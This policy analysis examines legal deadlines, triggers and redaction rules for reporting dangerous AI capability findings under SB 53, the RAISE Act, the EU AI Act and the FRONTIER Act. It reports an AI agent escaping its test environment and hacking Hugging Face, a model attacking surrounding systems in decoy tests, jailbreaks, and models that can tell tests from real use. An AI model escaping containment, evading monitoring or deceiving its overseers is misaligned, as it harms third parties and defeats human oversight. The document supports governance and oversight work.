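# Deadlines, redaction and audiences for mandatory disclosure of dangerous AI capability findings

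## What a dangerous capability finding is, and who needs to know

Rules on mandatory disclosure of dangerous capability findings require an AI developer to tell someone outside the company when its own tests show that a model could give serious help with an attack, or could itself act dangerously. The rules concern general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, because their useful skills can also be put to harmful use. A model that writes good software can help write malware, and one that explains laboratory methods can help a novice work towards a weapon. Developers have tested for such abilities since at least 2023, mostly under their own policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025, and noted that a few regulatory regimes had begun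 to turn parts of them into legal requirements.

A dangerous capability finding is a test result or judgement that a model can materially help cause, or itself cause, severe harm, whether or not any harm has happened. A clear example is OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice published on 7 August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. Based on expert assessments and internal tests over the previous few days, OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. Critical is the level above "High" on OpenAI's own written scale, and no earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond High. Astra had not harmed anyone. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

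### How a finding arises

Testing usually combines benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, with red-teaming, in which people or automated systems try to draw out dangerous behaviour or defeat a model's safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the danger of a capability, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output or restricting who may use it. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, while a red team can adapt its tests to a particular model and look for the worst case.

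How much either kind of test reveals depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, extra training and effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. They may give the model a command line or internet access, have it produce many answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticise one another. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have done. A careless test can therefore greatly underestimate a capability, and people who later misuse the model may be more thorough than the testers were. Tests can also overestimate what some attackers could do. Attackers differ in skill and computing power, so a result that took specialists an elaborate set-up to obtain may be a poor guide to what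 a novice could achieve. OpenAI's published Astra scores came from a version with special access for security work, and the ordinary product would behave differently.

A test that finds no dangerous capability is weak evidence that a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams with limited access or resources often overlook problems, and that results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they try. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go undetected.

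A raw score needs a baseline as well. An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with the model and without it, for example with only an internet search, and the difference is the model's own contribution. This matters most in biology, where a model may repeat alarming material that a determined reader could find anyway. An easier baseline is the developer's previous model, which OpenAI used for Astra. Astra scored 100% on one public benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a new benchmark from 20 software flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison shows improvement between models but doesn't measure how much further a human attacker would get with Astra than without any AI.

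Someone then has to judge the evidence against a risk threshold, a limit set in advance that requires specific action once a model crosses it. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, gives the example of a system that can substantially help malicious users conduct cyberattacks, which its developer may treat as an unacceptable risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold cannot be released until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and one that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development as well. Roughly, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human guidance, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such a system when given only the goal.

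Words like "many" and "well-protected" require judgement, and the developer is normally the one who judges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. It also found that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Like OpenAI in August, these developers had not yet shown that their models were either safe or dangerous. A disclosure rule that required proof of danger would miss most such cases, at least at the stage when warning is most useful.

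### Findings, incidents and flaws

An incident is something that has happened. In July 2026 an agent (an AI system that plans and acts over many steps) running on OpenAI models pursued a cybersecurity test so aggressively that it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, who rejects the word "rogue" and says the agent in effect cheated at its task. The break-in had a victim and left evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the break-in. Astra was not involved.

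Definitions of "incident" vary. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) reserves the word for actual harm and calls potential danger a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes "near harm" events, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, while recent regulation tends to define narrower categories based on harm. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues for paying attention to near misses because they are a source of learning. But a near miss is still an event, and a finding need not involve one. A rule that covered only events would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not the Astra finding.

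A flaw is a weakness that lets someone defeat a safeguard. The most common example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI's automated red-teaming found widely applicable jailbreaks, and when the company released GPT-5.6, it improved its filters to catch them. Developers can often fix flaws this way, but a capability has no equivalent patch. The model keeps the capability even if the developer adds safeguards, restricts access or doesn't release the model.

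The categories interact. A jailbreak matters far more on a model at the Critical level than on one without dangerous knowledge. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of disallowed requests and Astra refused 91.5%, which leaves about one in twelve for Astra's other layers of protection to stop. Incidents can also lead to findings. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. The definition of a finding also covers results like GPT-5.6 Sol's, which concern what a model might do without an attacker prompting it.

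### Who reads a disclosure, and what they can do with it

A disclosure can be split into three parts, and the value of each part depends on the reader. The first is the fact that the model has the capability. The second is the severity, meaning how far the capability exceeds the baseline and for what sort of user. The third is the method the testers used to bring the capability out, including their prompts, their tools and the model's output.

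| Reader | With the fact | With the severity | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers: bodies with a duty to act, such as regulators, government testing institutes and legislatures | Open an inquiry and ask for access to the model | Decide how urgently to act | Repeat the test and catch mistakes |
| Defenders: security teams, software maintainers, public health bodies | Start preparing | Choose what to protect first | Close the particular gaps that the test exposed |
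| Other developers | Test their own models for the same thing | Compare thresholds and safeguards | Improve their tests, or copy the capability |
| The public, including journalists, customers and outside researchers | Put questions to the company and the government | Judge whether the response is adequate | Check the claim, if they have the expertise |
| Misusers | Learn that an attempt is worth making | Pick the most promising line of attack | Skip the work of finding out how |

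Overseers have the strongest claim to all three. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of national security experts who learn of new cyber or biological capabilities and propose further tests or controls. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, adds that a government with advance notice can prepare its cybersecurity and police responses, and is less likely to overreact than one that learns of a powerful model from a company blog post. Belfield is writing about notice before training begins, but the argument also applies to findings. However, Kolt and colleagues note that reporting could fail if recipients lack the competence to protect the information, analyse it or respond to it.

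Defenders sometimes need specifics immediately. In one of the Astra tests, the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. General news that Astra was capable would have been nearly useless to those maintainers.

Other developers are a difficult audience because they are both competitors and potential allies in safety. *The Singapore Consensus* includes carefully defined risk thresholds among the information that rivals may see a benefit to themselves in sharing. The case for sharing information about flaws is stronger, because some flaws affect many companies' systems. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, found that reporting a flaw to one developer does not necessarily make it faster to report it to the next.

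### Information hazards

The last row of the table is the reason nobody proposes publishing everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), defining an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". False alarms fall outside this definition because they are not true.

Several of Bostrom's types of information hazard correspond fairly well to the parts of a disclosure. The method can be a data hazard, which comes from specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The bare fact that a capability exists carries some risk as an idea hazard, because showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it, even without specifics. A severity ranking can be an attention hazard, which comes from pointing at one danger among many. An adversary with many possible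 ways to cause harm faces a long search, and a published ranking shortens it even if every item was already public.

How much weight these deserve depends on the case, and Bostrom expressly declined to weigh them against the benefits of openness. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so they probably learn little from the news that one more model is good at hacking. They would learn much more from a working method. It also matters whether misusers can get the model. Someone who reads about an unreleased model can't use it, though they might try to steal it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it run), anyone may hold a copy, the developer cannot recall it, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

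Secrecy can also backfire because, as Bostrom observes, clumsy suppression draws interest. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An adversary who notices an obvious omission may infer that the missing information is valuable.

A disclosure rule has to weigh the benefits of delay and redaction against their harms. Delay gives defenders time to prepare before attackers learn of the finding, and redaction keeps the most useful details from attackers for longer. But both also hide the danger from people who could have acted on it, and both make mistakes harder to catch. If a developer withholds its method, outsiders can't tell whether weak elicitation made the result too low or whether the finding is exaggerated.

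Developers have reasons besides misuse to withhold findings. Kolt and colleagues name trade secrets, reputation and legal liability, and they warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some companies from testing rigorously. Voluntary commitments have tended to combine these reasons with concerns about misuse. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised public transparency about their safety work except where it would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" to a disproportionate degree (quoted in Belfield). They also agreed to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Members of the public cannot tell which exception a company used to leave something out of the published version.

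### Two clocks

Overseers and the public can do different things with a finding and pose different risks of leaking it, so there is no reason to tell them at the same time. Kolt and colleagues asked in 2024 whether timing should differ between governments and other recipients, but left the question open. Two periods need setting, the reporting deadline and the embargo. The reporting deadline is the longest time a developer may take to tell an overseer, counted from a trigger, which is the event or state of knowledge that starts the clock. The embargo is an agreed period in which people who can act on the finding know about it and the public does not. A short deadline is compatible with a long embargo, and in many cases it will be sensible to combine them.

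Without a rule, developers set both deadlines themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's policy, which "aims" to inform government when a model reaches a critical capability and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. The developer chooses what to include and does not commit to sharing evaluation reports with the public. With Astra, OpenAI published the finding and a provisional severity within a day of reaching its conclusion, gave supporting results 25 days later and promised more detail at release. In its August notice, it described work with government agencies only in the future tense. OpenAI said it was open because it believes in transparency with the public and the safety and security communities, and a company with a different belief could have waited.

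AI has too short a record to show how the reporting deadline or the embargo would work in practice, so most of the evidence has to come from older systems. Securities filings are the best comparison for the reporting deadline, because US public companies must report significant events on Form 8-K within days, often before they know the full story. The best comparison for the embargo is the disclosure of software flaws, because researchers who find a flaw have long had to decide how much time to give the software's maker to fix it before they make it public, which also informs attackers.

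## What AI laws and bills require developers to report

As of December 2026, California and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report certain dangers to a public body. New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Members of Congress have introduced several bills, but none has become law. The existing rules set deadlines of hours or days, but mostly for incidents. Developers usually report a dangerous capability finding to an overseer in a document due at the model's release or in a periodic summary.

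California was the first state to legislate, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act, which its legislators then amended to be closer to California's law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from METR for laboratory staff, describes the RAISE Act as quite similar to SB 53, apart from a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and more detailed requirements for developers' safety policies. Illinois's SB 315 is also relevant to developers.

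In Europe, the AI Act contains the binding duties, and the Safety and Security chapter of its voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

The table also covers the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, as its sponsors introduced it in July 2026. One of its sponsors has since revised it. The introduced version differs from SB 53 in several ways that matter for reporting findings.

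| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Bill, since revised |
| Trigger for an incident report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A serious incident | Facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred |
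| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Trigger and timing for findings | Deployment; summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Close to California's | Model report by the time of release; separate notice within two weeks of meeting a computing threshold | Deployment; summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months |
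| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; police for imminent danger; state attorneys general who opt in |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | Close to California's | Public summaries may omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | As in California, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms"; the Under Secretary gets an unredacted copy |
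| What becomes public | Safety policy and deployment report; anonymised incident report to the Legislature each year from 2027 | Safety policy and deployment report | Summaries of the safety policy and model report, where necessary | Safety policy, deployment report and redacted audit; anonymised incident report to Congress each year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for reporting failures | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

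The rules apply to developers above a certain scale. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the EU's threshold is 10^25. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER text place most of the duties concerning findings on "large" developers, but they define the term differently. Under SB 53, a large developer is one whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The FRONTIER text requires both revenue of more than $50 million over three years and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development. A heavily funded laboratory with modest sales could therefore count as large under the federal bill but not in California.

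### Incident reports

A developer covered by SB 53 must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The initial report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the incident section of the law as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The developer may amend the report as it learns more.

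The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The California Legislature listed four kinds, and three require actual harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

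Only the deception category can apply without injury or damage, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. So if a red team provokes a model into deceiving its overseers, the finding may be alarming, but it is not a reportable incident. Real events can also fall outside the definition, which makes the Hugging Face break-in a difficult test of the law.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

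The cyber part of this definition covers a model that carries out an attack on its own, but apparently not one that gives expert help to a human hacker who closely directs it. The July FRONTIER text closes most of this gap by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model might help with. Because developers' risk assessments under both texts are about catastrophic risk, this wording affects which findings they must report as well as which incidents.

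The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also does not require injury before a developer must report stolen weights or loss of control. If someone stole a frontier model's weights but, as far as anyone knew, had not yet used them, California's 15-day reporting period would not start. Under the FRONTIER text, the developer would have 72 hours to report from when it had enough facts to reasonably believe the theft had occurred. A signatory of the EU Code would have five days, because the Code treats theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

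The Code's other deadlines also depend on the type of harm. Kodama and Chen list two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Infrastructure disruption may have the shortest of these deadlines because it can spread while officials wait, whereas working out whether a model contributed to a death may take longer. The signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any corrective measures. SB 53 permits amended reports but does not require them.

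The FRONTIER text requires developers to report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, "except as provided" in the next paragraph, which gives them 24 hours to report imminent danger to a law enforcement agency. Read literally, this exception lets developers report the most dangerous incidents only to the police and not to the federal office with expertise in AI. The drafters probably meant the police report to be an additional requirement, and a short amendment could make that clear.

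SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this option complies with SB 53 by meeting the federal standard, which doesn't have to require any report to California. This would spare companies duplicate filings, but the state might no longer receive incident reports directly.

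### How findings come out

SB 53's main public disclosure is a transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, so a smaller frontier developer can comply without publishing any test results. Developers may put this information in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

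SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore share a model with outside testers without publishing a report. This is sensible, since a company that had to publish before inviting testers might invite fewer of them. But it also means that a developer can know about a dangerous capability for months before its public report is due.

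A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer may specify "another reasonable schedule" in writing without the office's agreement. The July FRONTIER text has almost the same duty, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to any alternative schedule.

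OpenAI's August 2026 finding about Astra illustrates the gap between these duties. SB 53 did not yet require a transparency report because OpenAI had not released the model, and it did not require an incident report because the finding was not an incident. The only remaining duty was the internal-use summary, which could be up to three months away. That summary would naturally cover the danger of Astra evading control inside OpenAI. It is much less clear whether it would cover the danger of outsiders misusing Astra after release, because that risk does not result from internal use. OpenAI published its finding within a day, though SB 53's deadlines would probably have allowed it to wait.

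SB 53's incident clause is somewhat at odds with the law's stated purpose. In the findings at the start of the law, the Legislature wrote that incident reporting enables government to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But a capability can emerge in testing well before it causes an incident, and the clause does not cover it until then.

Two other parts of SB 53 partly fill the gap. The first requires large developers to publish and follow a safety policy, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. As Kodama and Chen point out, the commitments in a framework are legally binding. If a company promised in its framework to tell the government within, say, five days of crossing a capability threshold, California could fine the company for breaking that promise. But the company decides whether to make such a promise, because SB 53 requires the framework to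 describe how the developer approaches thresholds and critical safety incidents, not to set a deadline for reporting findings. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also gives whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing safety risks if they tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they do not need to wait for an incident or a release. An employee's report is therefore the only channel in SB 53 through which a finding could reach the authorities at any time, but it is a fallback that depends on someone being willing to risk their career.

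#### The European model report

The EU requires notification earlier in a model's life. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computing threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The amount of computation triggers this duty regardless of test results, so the notice isn't a report of a finding.

A signatory of the Code reports its findings to the AI Office in a model report, due by the time it places the model on the market. The report sets out the signatory's assessment of systemic risks (the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models) and its reasons for considering them acceptable. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence generally, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so the EU rules are likely to cover some findings that SB 53 would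 not. The Code also calls for independent external evaluators in most cases and recommends that evaluation teams have at least twenty business days with a model before release.

A signatory must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for example because better elicitation reveals a stronger capability than the original tests did. It must then give the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. This is the closest any rule in force comes to a short deadline for reporting findings. However, it applies only after release, and the five days start only once the update is confirmed, so a slow internal review can delay the report.

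#### Deferred publication and outside assessors in the FRONTIER text

The July FRONTIER text keeps California's basic design, with a public report at deployment, but adds an exception for confidential releases. A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security may delay publication until it first deploys the model without those obligations. It must still send the report to the Under Secretary before or at the same time as the confidential deployment. The text sets no maximum length for this embargo, so a developer that never deployed the model without those obligations would never have to publish.

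The text would also give the government a source of findings other than the developer. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The organisation would report at least every six months on any failure or material weakness in the developer's management of catastrophic risk. It would have to send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. Six months is a long time given how quickly models now improve, although the organisation could report more often.

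### Confidentiality, redaction and penalties

Unlike deployment reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act under SB 53, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a records request. The Office of Emergency Services must also limit access to internal-use summaries to staff who specifically need them. The Office or the Attorney General may share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. This permission does not mention internal-use summaries, which are the documents most likely to contain a finding about an unreleased model.

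From 1 January 2027 the office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The early reports may contain very little, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and the definition of an incident excludes most events without injury. A count of zero would be hard to interpret. The July FRONTIER text provides for a similar annual report to Congress and the President, starting in 2028. Neither text requires such a report on findings.

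SB 53 lets a developer redact its public documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The redaction clause does not require the developer to send the original to the state, so the Office of Emergency Services may know no more than an ordinary reader about what a company cut from its transparency report.

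The U.S. House of Representatives bill of July 2026 would change this by requiring the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any publication it had redacted. Large developers would also have to commission an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety policies, but the bill is inconsistent about which version of the audit report the Under Secretary would receive. The section on audits would require them to send the redacted report, while the general rule on redactions seems to require the full version, which a company with unfavorable findings would prefer not to send.

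In the EU, a signatory gives the AI Office its model report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It publishes a summary only when, and only to the extent, necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would undermine its safeguards. The EU thus guarantees its regulator more information than California does, but guarantees the public less.

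SB 53's penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large frontier developer fails to publish or submit a required document or to report an incident. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for them. Even for large developers, $1 million is small next to the cost of delaying a major release. The July FRONTIER text has the same figure but treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. That gives a developer a much stronger reason to file late rather than never. For the biggest companies, the EU's maximum, which scales with turnover, is the largest.

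The laws also punish false disclosures. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, wherever a developer makes them, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The FRONTIER text is narrower, covering only statements in transparency reports that the developer knows are inaccurate or give a false impression. Some protection for honest mistakes is important when a finding is based on uncertain tests, since developers would otherwise have a reason to delay reporting until they were sure. SB 53 seems to provide this protection while still covering misleading statements outside transparency reports, such as in a blog post.

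### Changes under way

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an order to state agencies in September 2026. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a response to alarm over rogue AI incidents and a revival of parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order cannot change SB 53's deadlines, because those are in the statute.

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan, which tracks legislation, lists the original bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since produced a revised version. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet*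 (2026), Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

The official summary of the July version, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes a ban on new substantive state obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models. The revised bill does not override stronger state laws, so a state could go further than Congress by, for example, adding a deadline for findings, though developers might then have to meet several different deadlines. The revision also sets no binding federal safety standards. The reporting provisions described above are from the July version, and anyone drafting from them should compare the wording with Trahan's newer text.

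Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October after a leak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. The main issue for disclosure is again state law. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the draft would override some state laws, and that Anthropic considered the wording imprecise and planned to rewrite it. It is therefore too early to tell how the bill would affect reporting duties like California's.

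The White House has relied on voluntary commitments, set out in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that the White House's AI task force later set dates for this work. Six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Auditors may well find dangerous capabilities, but none of these measures sets a deadline for reporting such findings to the government.

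Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is one of two other proposals that would make the government less dependent on developers' reports. It would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. An overseer would have to consider the evidence before release, but a developer might still keep an early finding to itself until it was ready to apply.

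Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and have since published a discussion draft. The bill would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Officials would then produce some of the findings themselves, so the government could learn of dangers found in those tests almost as soon as the developer does. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers' own reports would remain the government's main source of findings until the middle of 2028.

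## Choosing what starts the clock

How soon an overseer learns of a dangerous capability depends on what starts the clock as well as on the length of the deadline. If a developer has 24 hours to report from the day it formally decides that a model is dangerous, but takes three months to decide, the overseer hears much later than it would under a 15-day deadline that ran from the first worrying test.

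Findings tend to build up gradually. A tester gets a surprising result, which someone may have predicted months earlier. Colleagues try to repeat it, people come to believe it, and eventually a committee decides what it means. A rule could start the clock at any of these points.

| Trigger | Who controls the moment | How a developer could delay it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarming result | Testers, and whoever schedules the tests | Test late or with weak elicitation | Many |
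| Replicated result | Whoever decides when to repeat the test | Put off the repeat, or keep changing the set-up | Few, unless both tests share a fault |
| Reasonable belief | Nobody entirely, since the clock depends on facts that an overseer can review later | Avoid collecting the facts or writing them down | Some |
| Formal determination | The company's managers | Postpone the decision or ask for more evidence | Very few |
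| Forecast | Whoever makes the forecast | Make no forecast, or keep it vague | Possibly many, depending on the forecaster |

Requiring a second test removes most false alarms. Suppose a developer tests a model for 200 dangerous skills, and the model has two of them. Each test detects a real danger 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If every first alarm started the clock, the developer would file about twelve reports, ten of them false. If the clock started only after a second alarm for the same skill, the developer would file about one false report for every two rounds of testing and still catch about 80% of the real dangers.

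This calculation assumes that the errors in the two tests are independent, and often they aren't. If the answers to a benchmark were in a model's training data, as OpenAI feared with one of Astra's benchmarks, the model will do just as well the second time. Replication can also be slow. A team can rerun a benchmark in an afternoon, but to repeat an uplift study it has to recruit new participants, so this trigger would probably cause the longest delays in biology.

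A reasonable-belief trigger is harder to manipulate than a formal decision because the developer does not choose the date. The clock starts once the developer has facts that would lead a competent person to conclude that the model has a dangerous capability, even if no one at the company has concluded this. An overseer can later read the test logs and messages and decide that the clock started earlier than the company claimed. However, the start date is less clear, and a nervous company might tell its staff not to put suspicions in writing.

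What the developer must believe also affects when the clock starts. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and on 1 September it stated that Astra had them. A trigger requiring a reasonable belief that the model *was* Critical might have started the clock almost four weeks later than one requiring a belief that it *might be*.

Starting the clock at a company's formal determination produces very few false alarms, since no company wants to declare its own product dangerous without good reason. US rules on reporting cyberattacks to investors do this, starting the clock when the company decides that an attack is material. But managers decide when to meet, how much evidence is enough and which evidence to use. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 staff, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its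 models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that Anthropic did not adequately support this conclusion. Under a rule tied to formal determinations, this objection would not have started the clock.

Only a forecast can warn an overseer before a dangerous capability exists. Forecasts work best for things that are easy to measure and predict, such as the computing power that triggers the EU's two-week notice. Capabilities are much harder to predict. If a forecast starts the clock, a company could also avoid the deadline by not making forecasts, and it would then lose a useful tool for planning safeguards.

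### The Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 had been in force for less than a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face reported an intrusion first, and five days later OpenAI announced that two models it had been testing were responsible. OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. The news was public by 21 July. Herbosch (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also told the European AI Office, and argues that the EU's AI Act made the break-in reportable but might not cover future incidents.

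The reporting clock never started in California. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Loss of control is the obvious category for it, but SB 53 covers only loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", and nobody was hurt. The agents had not stolen a frontier model's weights, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophic risk.

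Deception was the closest fit, as the only category that doesn't require harm. The agents had got past OpenAI's controls, and the exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception arguably didn't apply because this was a test of hacking skill. But an agent that cheats at a task by breaking out of its environment has not necessarily deceived its developer. California probably could not have fined a company for failing to report the incident, though a cautious company might have reported it anyway.

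OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI's narrow definition of these incidents would cover only conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data.

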